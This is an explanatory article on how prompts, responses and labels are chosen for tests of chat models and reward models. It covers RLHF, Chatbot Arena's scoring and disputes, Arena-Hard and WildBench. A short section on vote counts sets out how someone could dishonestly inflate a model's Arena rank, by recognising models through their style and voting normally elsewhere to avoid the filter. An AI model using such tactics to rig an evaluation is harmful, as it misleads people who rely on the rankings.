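# Real user prompts and authored prompts in tests of language models and reward models

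## What a test is made of: prompts, responses and labels

A language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot is a language model trained further to answer what people type. Much of what people type, such as a request for a cover letter or for advice about a quarrel, has no single correct answer that a program could check. To test a model on such requests, researchers collect its responses and have people or another language model judge them. The result depends partly on which requests the researchers chose. A *user prompt*, or in-the-wild prompt, is a message that someone sent to a chatbot for their own purposes and that researchers took from its logs. An *authored prompt* is a prompt that a researcher, a paid worker or a model wrote for a dataset or a test.

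Developers use judgments of responses for training as well as testing, usually through a second model called a reward model. They therefore face the same choice of prompts when they train and test reward models.

### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should predict how much people would prefer that response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure of that name (RLHF), which made reward models common. Developers start with a language model that can follow requests. They collect preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one, and train a reward model on them. Then the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

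The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If a reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give, it minimises the average over all pairs of

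loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a person prefers A. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.20 and training changes the scores only slightly. If the person chose B, which had a predicted probability of 0.18, the loss is 1.70 and training adjusts the scores about four and a half times as strongly.

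The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so scores can't be compared across prompts, and tests of reward models compare responses to the same prompt. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that when their reward model scored one response higher by a given margin, paid workers preferred that response about as often as the formula predicts. They claimed this accuracy only for data like the training data and for people whom their workers represent well, so the result doesn't show how accurate such a model is on ordinary users' messages.

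RLHF trains the language model to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the divergence between the new model's output probabilities and those of the model it started from. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The average is taken over a set of prompts, which someone also has to choose.

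Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without any further training. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used N = 16 to measure how much each reward model helped.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It treats the language model as its own reward model. The implied reward of a response is β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a term that is the same for both responses and cancels. The old probability is the one the model gave the response before this training. Putting this reward into the loss above gives the DPO loss. If β is 0.1 and the model has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that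 of the rejected one, the difference in implied reward is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14. That gives a predicted preference of only 0.53, so the loss keeps pushing the two probabilities apart.

Developers now also use training signals that don't come from reward models. Lambert now treats RLHF as one part of what developers do after a model's initial training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also describes using rubrics, or lists of explicit criteria, for open-ended requests. A judge model, which is a language model prompted to grade responses, applies the criteria and combines the results into one reward.

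### Changing one ingredient at a time

Every test of a language model or reward model combines prompts, responses and labels. Its designers decide separately who writes the prompts, which models write the responses, and who or what labels the responses. In a language model test, the model being tested writes the responses, and its score is calculated from their labels. For a reward model, the designers fix the responses and labels beforehand, and the score is the share of prompts on which the reward model rates the response with the best label highest.

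Scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts, can change a lot when only the responses change. A judge model compares the tested model's response to each prompt with a baseline model's response, and the score is the tested model's win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, with itself, which gives a win rate of 50% by construction. They kept the same model, benchmark prompts and judge, but the win rate fell to 22.9% when they told the model to be as concise as possible and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

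They then kept the prompts and responses and changed only the labels. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two responses and the prompt's difficulty, and used it to recompute the win rate as if the responses had been equally long. The concise version now scored 41.9% and the detailed version 51.6%, which reduced the gap from 41 points to about 10.

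The choice of prompts can have an effect of similar size, even when all of them come from users. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate users' prompts from 1 to 10 for how well they would test a model. They then looked up how users had voted between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 prompts from the top of the scale and 50 from the bottom. GPT-4 won 52% of the time on the high-rated prompts and 22% on the low-rated ones, and the rest were ties or losses. With 50 prompts in each group, each figure has a sampling error of around 6 or 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The models and the labelling method were the same for both groups, so a finding about user prompts depends on which ones the researchers kept.

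Describing a test by its prompts also leaves open where its responses and labels come from. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, are user prompts. In its section on factual accuracy, however, some of the responses come from models that Malik and colleagues had instructed to make subtle errors, and the labels come from two language models that had to agree. For the section on precise instructions, they added a constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u", to each user's message, so even the prompts in that section are only partly written by users.

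### Who writes the prompts

The best-known authored prompts for training reward models come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online, through MTurk and Upwork. A worker wrote a message asking for help with any text-based task, saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one and continued the conversation from it. For a separate harmlessness set, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two. The workers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

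The same person thus supplied the prompt and the label. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers selected workers for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues and did not screen them for the quality of their choices. The workers' choices later turned out to match the researchers' own only about 63% of the time, while random choices would match 50% of the time.

Researchers can also write the prompts themselves. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench. The researchers chose eight categories, including writing, roleplay, coding and mathematics, and wrote ten questions per category, each with a follow-up.

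AlpacaEval's prompts come from five existing test sets, which *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) combined to resemble the messages that visitors typed into a public demonstration of Alpaca, an early chat model. Privacy ruled out releasing the messages themselves. The combined set has 252 prompts from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data, 80 from Vicuna's test set and 156 from Koala's.

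Most open research takes its user prompts from two logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. For WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free chatbots running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a public website, without registration, and asked visitors to agree to the collection and release of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, from about 210,000 IP addresses. Zheng and colleagues collected them between April and August 2023 on the site that hosts Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare anonymous models and vote. Neither release contains preference labels, so anyone who builds a test from them has to add labels and, for newer models, new responses.

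The users recorded in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat wanted different things. Zheng and colleagues describe most LMSYS users as hobbyists and researchers interested in trying the latest models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, accordingly treat LMSYS-Chat-1M as a record of people evaluating models, with shorter exchanges and more ill-defined tasks, and WildChat as closer to everyday needs. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) likewise calls the LMSYS conversations evaluation sessions, which is probably too sweeping. The site also offered a plain chat with a single model, and nearly half of the conversations are with the site's default model, a version of Vicuna. This suggests that many visitors simply started chatting.

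WildChat's users are not representative of the public. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that a free service without a login may attract people with lower incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who want explicit or prohibited material. About a quarter of the users' IP addresses were in Russia or China. Some messages in the log are also not part of a conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes of activity late in an expanded release that runs to July 2025, so it uses only conversations from before September 2024.

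Real prompts can also come from chat histories that users donate. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 existing ChatGPT users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They requested their records under European data protection law and gave them to the researchers. These people had been using a product they chose, on their own accounts, and their conversations run longer than WildChat's.

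"Crowdsourced" can mean authored prompts in one paper and user prompts in another, so a reader has to check whether the writers were working for the dataset. Bai and colleagues use "crowdworkers" for people they paid to write prompts, and Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, contrast "crowdsourcing" with prompts from real users. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* calls Chatbot Arena a "crowdsourcing benchmark platform", though its visitors bring their own questions and are unpaid.

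### How far the sets differ

Lin and colleagues compared four benchmarks that use judge models. Two of them consist of user prompts that their makers filtered for difficulty. Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, and those in WildBench, Lin and colleagues' own benchmark, come from WildChat.

| Benchmark | Number of prompts | Source | Mean query length, in characters | Task mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
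| MT-Bench | 80 | Researchers | 202 | Ten questions in each of eight categories |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | Mixture of earlier test sets | 165 | Over half information-seeking, 6% coding, 3% mathematics |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Chatbot Arena users | 406 | Over 57% coding and debugging |
| WildBench | 1,024 | WildChat users | 979 | Spread more evenly over 12 categories |

The average WildBench query is almost six times as long as the average AlpacaEval query. Including the earlier turns of the conversation, WildBench prompts average 3,402 characters. A typical AlpacaEval prompt is a request for the capital of Australia, while one WildBench user asked for the full file structure for a business simulation game.

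Part of this gap comes from filtering, since WildBench leaves out very short queries and tasks that all of its grading models rated as easy. The gap is less consistent in unfiltered logs. Counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, the average message is 19 tokens long in Anthropic's crowdworker data, 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 296 in WildChat. But prompts in Dolly, which experts wrote, average 110 tokens, more than the user prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A minority of very long messages also raises the WildChat average considerably, as the standard deviation is over five times the mean.

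User prompts and authored prompts do not differ consistently in subject either. When Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of WildChat's English conversations, 61.9% were requests for writing help or creative writing. Only 6.7% were about coding, which is close to the coding share in AlpacaEval and far below that in Arena-Hard. But in LMSYS-Chat-1M, coding and software form the largest group of topics. *WildVis* (2024), which maps both logs, found a cluster of requests for Midjourney image prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Some clusters may not reflect what people commonly ask, because Zheng and colleagues found two in LMSYS-Chat-1M with many near-identical messages, which they suspect came from scripts.

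## How Chatbot Arena turns users' votes into a ranking

People who design tests for chat models usually check the tests' rankings against those of Chatbot Arena, the site where Zheng and colleagues collected LMSYS-Chat-1M. Visitors to the site supply both the prompts and the labels. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and partner universities started it in spring 2023 as part of a research group called LMSYS. The project became a company called LMArena in 2025, and the company shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

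Arena calls each comparison a battle. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor types a prompt and sees two responses side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The platform chooses the models. The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes with one of four buttons, which stand for a win by either model, a tie or two bad responses. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking, nor do votes from a separate mode in which visitors pick the two models themselves.

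After voting, visitors can continue the conversation with two newly drawn models. Both new models receive the winning response as part of the conversation, so some of the text they respond to comes from another model. LMArena (2025) examined votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 70% were the first in their session. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini models did better when the earlier response also came from a Gemini model.

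### From votes to scores

Arena uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as reward models, but with one score per model instead of one per response. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the calculation. Each battle becomes a row of data with +1 for the left-hand model, −1 for the right-hand model and 0 for every other model. A logistic regression then estimates each model's score from the votes.

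The published number, the Arena score, puts these strengths on the scale of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

A lead of 44 points gives odds of 10^(44/400), or 1.29 to 1, so the higher-rated model should win about 56% of the time. With a lead of 100 points, it should win 64% of the time.

Leads among the best models are often small. In December 2025, LMArena published its ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, with a worked example that fits the basic formula to votes released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash came tenth with 1,061. By the formula, Pro would beat Flash only 59% of the time.

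As with reward models, only differences between scores are meaningful, so a vote that both responses are bad can't lower both models' scores. At most, it counts as evidence that the two models are equally strong. To compare scores from different months, LMArena fixed one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and measured all others relative to it.

Each score comes with a 95% confidence interval, and models whose intervals overlap can share a rank. In the July 2025 example, the interval ran from 1,118 to 1,131 for the first model, from 1,082 to 1,114 for the second and from 1,078 to 1,108 for the third. The first model's interval was entirely above the second's, but the second and third models' intervals overlapped, so those two could share a rank.

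Arena doesn't use every vote, and it doesn't weight them all equally. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists the changes since July 2025:

- For the most frequently repeated prompts, Arena keeps only a limited number of battles. This removes about 10% of all votes.
- It discards conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, for example by asking its name. These account for less than 4% of votes.
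- It gives battles more weight the less often they appear in the data, so that models with a long history don't dominate the fit. This widens the intervals and produces more ties.
- Since September 2025 it has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

### Style control

People may vote for a response because it is long or neatly formatted. Style control, which LMSYS introduced in August 2024, estimates this effect from the votes and removes it from the scores. It adds terms to the regression:

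P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength of A − strength of B + γ × z)))

Here z is a difference in style between the two responses, and γ is a coefficient that the regression estimates together with the models' strengths. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the sum of both lengths, which LMSYS then normalises. Before normalising, a difference of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens. The regression has three more terms for the numbers of headers, lists and bold text.

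Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of the normalised length difference equals about 43 Arena points, which gives the longer response a 56% chance of winning when the two models are equally strong. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because responses with lists also tend to be longer.

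The correction changed the ranking considerably. "Hard prompts" in the table are a subset that Arena selects for difficulty.

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (latest ChatGPT version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
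| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The corrected ranking uses the same prompts, responses and votes as the original, so it differs only because LMSYS analysed the votes differently. Whether it is better depends on why people prefer long responses. A response that works through its reasoning is longer and may also be correct more often. If so, the regression lowers the model's score for giving better answers. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it wanted to run randomised trials.

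Arena later added terms for emojis and for tone, which another language model rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With these terms included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. In August 2025, Arena went back to the plain formula for its search leaderboard after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

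### Who votes, and on what

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported just over 240,000 votes and found that they agreed well with those of expert raters. Angelopoulos, the site's chief executive, said in *$100M in eight months* that by late June 2026 it had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations and had over 10 million visitors a month. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Many conversations take place in a direct mode, which offers a single model and no voting.

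Most of the prompts are new. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and counts two prompts as duplicates if their similarity in meaning scores at least 0.7. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate on any earlier day, and less than 1% appeared in widely used benchmarks. Developers would therefore find it hard to train a model on the exact questions, but they could still train it on similar ones.

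The duplicates show that many visitors come to test models. Some people repeatedly typed the same prompt to see how different pairs of models handled it. Others used known trick questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", and these became more common when a company released a new model. Variations of "hi" made up another 2.1% of the data.

In LMArena's data from 2025, slightly more than half of the prompts were in English and about a third counted as hard. The shares of hard prompts and coding prompts had grown since the company redesigned the site that May. The much narrower "expert" category, which the company introduced in November 2025, covers 5.5% of prompts.

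Arena describes these voters only in general terms, as a mixture of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, so it's difficult to say how much they differ from ordinary chatbot users. But some votes now come from people who visited the site to use a model rather than to compare two. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of direct-mode sessions into battles partway through, and since May it has counted those votes. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog*, the prompts in these sessions are longer and harder than those in ordinary battles and more often involve coding or detailed instructions.

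These votes were also biased towards the response on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects for both biases as it does for style, with an extra term in the regression.

### Private testing and unequal access to data

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names and see the scores before deciding what to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that this practice favours a few large companies, and that a company's score is too high if it tests many variants and publishes only the best result. The paper reports that Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Its authors come from several universities and research institutes and from Cohere, which develops models that compete on the leaderboard.

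Part of this effect is chance. Suppose a company enters 50 copies of the same model and each receives 3,000 votes. Sampling error spreads their scores by about 6 points around the true value, and the highest of the 50 will on average be about 14 points too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar figure, around 11 points, and adds that the advantage disappears as new votes come in after the release. LMArena rejects the much larger estimate in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, over 100 points, which comes from a simulation in which the researchers chose how widely the scores vary. That objection is sound, but a small gain can still matter among closely ranked models. In the July 2025 example, 11 points would have lifted the eighth model to fourth place.

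Real variants differ from one another, however, and if Arena's voters truly prefer one of them, new votes won't remove its lead. LMArena considers this an advantage, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. It also says that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. This is a better answer to the charge of secret favouritism than to the charge of inequality, since a company that can afford to build 27 variants has more chances to find one that suits Arena's voters.

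The other complaint is that companies receive unequal amounts of data. A company sees the prompts its models answer, so it learns more about Arena's users when its models appear more often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, and that proprietary models together received 61.4%. LMArena replied that the paper undercounted open models, giving them 8.8% when the correct figure was 40.9%. The two sides may disagree less than this suggests, because the 8.8% leaves out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but which the paper doesn't class as open source, and the paper's 61.4% for proprietary models leaves 38.6% for all the others. LMArena also confirmed that it shows the best models more often, to make the site more pleasant to use.

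To measure how much Arena data improves a model, the researchers trained versions of one on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested these versions on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares responses. Training on Arena data raised the win rate by up to 112%.

Only the training data changed between these versions, so the gain comes from the Arena data. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and no human votes, and that the result therefore isn't evidence about Chatbot Arena itself. Nobody measured whether the Arena data also wins a model more votes, but it seems likely to, because Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena's users and its rankings correlate closely with Arena's. The experiment can't separate overfitting from real improvement, since a model trained on users' requests may simply have become better at answering them.

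Arena has since changed some of its rules but kept private testing. Since September 2025, it has marked the scores of models tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. It also publishes a list of the models it has retired, which addresses another of the paper's criticisms. According to its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately, and Arena gives these companies conversation data to help them improve their models.

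### The Llama 4 Maverick variant

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, but many users found the released model worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the leaderboard and announced stricter rules. A company that wants a score on release day must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the score if they differ.

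The votes for the experimental version were real, and the basic formula still placed it ninth in the July 2025 example. The score misled people because it belonged to a model they couldn't use. The case also showed how much a developer can gain by adapting a model's style to these voters. Surge AI describes the experimental version answering a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of a plain reply.

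Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It sells human evaluations and so competes with Arena. Careful raters will also disagree fairly often when they have four buttons to choose from, for instance when one of them chooses a tie. The 52% figure is hard to reconcile with the good agreement Chiang and colleagues found between voters and experts, although the models and the voters have changed since then.

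### How many votes it takes to move a model

A small number of votes can change a model's rank. For evenly matched models, one percentage point in the win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points. If a model has won half of its 3,000 votes, 60 additional wins raise its win rate to 51%. In the July 2025 example, 7 rating points separated the fifth model from the eighth. Arena's weighting of battles changes the exact number of wins needed, but not its order of magnitude.

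Someone who wanted to add such votes dishonestly would first have to recognise the model, because the platform chooses both models and hides their names. The easiest way is to ask the model what it is, but Arena discards those conversations. A voter might also recognise a model by its distinctive style, which this filter would miss. Arena designed its filter for unusual voting patterns to remove votes unrelated to the quality of the responses. It may catch people who always favour one company, but a manipulator might avoid detection by voting honestly in all other battles.

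### Arena as a business

Arena was an academic project until 2025, and it now earns money from the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI developers and other businesses evaluations based on its users' feedback. Its January 2026 press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies Arena works with. The $150 million investment valued Arena at $1.7 billion.

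Angelopoulos announced in June 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $100 million, which Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, attributes to the paid evaluations. This figure projects recent sales over a full year rather than totalling the previous twelve months' revenue. In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Arena said then that the world needed a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on this role.

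Arena now has a paid service, so it might favour its customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out before that service existed, and its findings concern unequal access rather than payment. Arena has published its ranking code and some of its votes, and it logs changes to its method, so outsiders can verify that a set of votes produces a given ranking. They can't check the unpublished votes or how Arena chose which models to show.

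Customers could also gain an advantage without Arena favouring them. According to the press release, they use Arena's evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences". If Arena's data helps a model on Arena-like prompts, as the training experiment suggests, the models of companies that buy detailed feedback should rise on the public leaderboard. Readers can't tell from the Arena score alone whether those models have improved for everyone or only for Arena's voters.

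### Agent Mode

In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Mode, in which a model carries out longer tasks with tools such as web search, file editing and a command line. Its leaderboard doesn't use votes between two responses. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. It used five signals at launch:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
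- whether the model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

A model's score on each signal is its average result minus the average over all models, and the overall ranking combines the signals. If users marked 62% of one model's tasks as successful and 55% of tasks across all models, its score would be 7 percentage points. No user sees two models side by side, but the comparison is fair because random assignment gives each model a similar mixture of users and tasks. Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in one week. Writing code was the largest group at 17.5%, followed by research at 10.8%.

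The prompts still come from users, but the labels now come partly from what people write and do during a task, and partly from the computer the model is working on. These labels depend heavily on how they are defined. The correction signal at first counted only whether a model fixed its mistakes, so a model that made none earned no credit. The signal for failed commands had the same flaw. The *Leaderboard Changelog* records that Arena redefined both signals in the autumn of 2026 and many models' scores on the failed-command signal shifted.

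In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which uses the same sessions to measure failures such as unauthorised actions. In November it reorganised the agent leaderboard again and, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, dropped the signal for non-existent tools. The main agent index now combines four signals.

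## How chat logs are filtered into a fixed benchmark

Chatbot Arena needs thousands of votes to rank a new model, so developers can't use it to check every version they train. Many instead use a fixed benchmark, with the same prompts for every model and a judge model in place of the voters. Building such a benchmark from chat logs requires choosing a few hundred prompts from hundreds of thousands. Arena-Hard and WildBench, both from 2024, select their prompts in different ways.

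### Arena-Hard

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard with an automatic pipeline called BenchBuilder. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, non-English prompts and conversations with more than one turn. An embedding model turned each remaining prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm used these numbers to group the prompts into 4,000 topics.

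GPT-4 Turbo then read each prompt and decided which of seven qualities it had:

- specificity: the prompt asks for a well-defined output
- domain knowledge: a good answer requires knowledge of a particular field
- complexity: the task has several parts or levels
- problem-solving: the model has to work out a solution and can't simply recite facts
- creativity: the task calls for a new idea or approach
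- technical accuracy: the answer has to be precise and correct
- real-world application: the task relates to something people do in practice

A prompt's score is the number of qualities it has. "Yo, what up my brother" scored 0, and a question about who was US president in 1975 scored 4. A physics exercise about an accelerating aeroplane scored 6, lacking only creativity. A request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video scored 7.

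Li and colleagues discarded every prompt that scored below 6 and every topic with a mean score below 5. They then picked 250 of the more than 500 remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each, which gave the benchmark its 500 prompts. The cut-off of 6 would exclude most Arena prompts. When GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75,000 of them on the same qualities, only 17.9% had six or more and 0.2% had all seven.

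To check the scoring, the researchers had three other models label 200 prompts and took the majority label. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the majority 85.6% of the time, so strong models apply the seven definitions in much the same way, though people might apply them differently. Scoring all 200,000 prompts cost about $500.

Li and colleagues test a model by having GPT-4 Turbo compare each of its answers to the 500 prompts with the answer of a baseline model, an early version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own answer, then chooses one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". Given a request for a folk tune in text notation, for example, it composed one and then rated GPT-4's melody slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, mainly because GPT-4's had a more traditional two-part structure.

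Judge models can favour whichever answer comes first, so the judge compares each pair in both orders, giving 1,000 verdicts per model. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the results into a win rate against the baseline. In the 2024 ranking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 79.3% and Llama 2 7B scored 4.6%. Testing one model cost about $20.

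### WildBench

Lin and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat's million conversations. They first removed:

- messages of fewer than 10 or more than 3,000 tokens
- conversations with more than five turns
- non-English and toxic conversations
- messages that closely resembled another one
- all but the last conversation from each device, so that no user could contribute many similar tasks

They kept the earlier turns of the remaining conversations, so a tested model may have to answer the fifth message of an exchange.

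GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus then rated each task on a five-point scale from "very easy" to "very hard". Lin and colleagues removed a task only if all three models rated it easy or very easy, a much milder filter than Arena-Hard's requirement of six qualities out of seven. They sampled 1,500 of the remaining tasks, keeping the mix of categories close to WildChat's. Human reviewers then removed the nonsensical ones with the help of short summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, leaving 1,024 tasks. WildChat's maintainers agreed to keep these conversations out of the public release so that developers wouldn't train on them by accident.

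Each task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted and people reviewed. One user asked for a beautiful, poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. The checklist for that task covers the length, the style and the historical references, among other things. The judge model receives the checklist with the responses. Without checklists, the correlation between WildBench's grades and Arena scores fell from 0.925 to 0.905, a small difference for a comparison of 14 models.

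WildBench has two metrics. For WB-Score, the judge grades each response on its own from 1 to 10. Lin and colleagues subtract 5 from each grade and double the result, so that a borderline response scores 0 and a response graded 8 scores 6. For WB-Reward, the judge compares the tested model's response with a baseline's and gives one of five verdicts:

| Verdict on the tested model | Reward |
|---|---|
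| Much better | +1 |
| Slightly better | +0.5 |
| Tie | 0 |
| Slightly worse | −0.5 |
| Much worse | −1 |

Suppose a model is much better on 30 of 100 tasks, slightly better on 25, tied on 20, slightly worse on 15 and much worse on 10. Its total is 30 + 12.5 − 7.5 − 10 = 25, or an average of 0.25 per task. The leaderboard multiplies the average by 100, so the model scores 25 on a scale from −100 to 100.

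A length rule corrects for the judge's preference for long responses. A narrow win becomes a tie if the winning response is more than K characters longer than the losing one. In the example, if ten of the 25 narrow wins came from responses that much longer, the model loses 10 × 0.5 = 5 points and scores 20. The rule also raises the score when it turns a narrow loss to a much longer baseline response into a tie. It never changes a "much better" or "much worse" verdict.

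Lin and colleagues tried several values of K and recommend 500 because it gave the highest correlation with Arena's ranking. Since they used this correlation to choose K, it is slightly weaker as independent evidence for the benchmark.

The final WB-Reward is the average of a model's scores against three baselines of different strength. Without the length rule, GPT-4o scored 1.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, 46.3 against Claude 3 Haiku and 59.3 against Llama 2 70B, for an average of 35.7.

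### Filtered prompts against random ones

Li and colleagues tested whether filtered user prompts make a better benchmark than randomly sampled ones. They ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 WildChat prompts and took two prompts from each of the 125 best topics to form a set called Wild-Hard-Auto. They compared this set with 250 prompts drawn at random from WildChat, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for both. They ran a similar test on Chatbot Arena prompts, comparing Arena-Hard with two random samples of 500.

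The benchmark was evaluated with three measures. Spearman correlation compares the order of the models on the benchmark with their order on Arena, and is 100% if the two are identical. Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Confidence agreement is the average score over all model pairs, where a pair scores +1 if both rankings confidently put it in the same order, −1 if they confidently disagree, and 0 if either ranking can't separate the two models.

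| Prompts | Spearman correlation | Separability | Confidence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, filtered | 91.5% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| WildChat, random | 45.5% | 75.6% | 36.4% |
| Arena, filtered | 94.7% | 80.5% | 84.2% |
| Arena, random sample 1 | 64.7% | 74.7% | 57.5% |
| Arena, random sample 2 | 72.5% | 76.3% | 66.1% |

Within each log, the source of the prompts and the judge stayed the same, so the gain comes from the selection. The WildChat percentages are consistent with a comparison of ten models. With ten models, a correlation of 91.5% means that a model is typically about one place away from its position on Arena, and 45.5% means about three places. A few misplaced models can change the correlation a lot in such a small group, so the exact size of the WildChat gap is uncertain. In the Arena test, which used 20 models, the gap was smaller but in the same direction.

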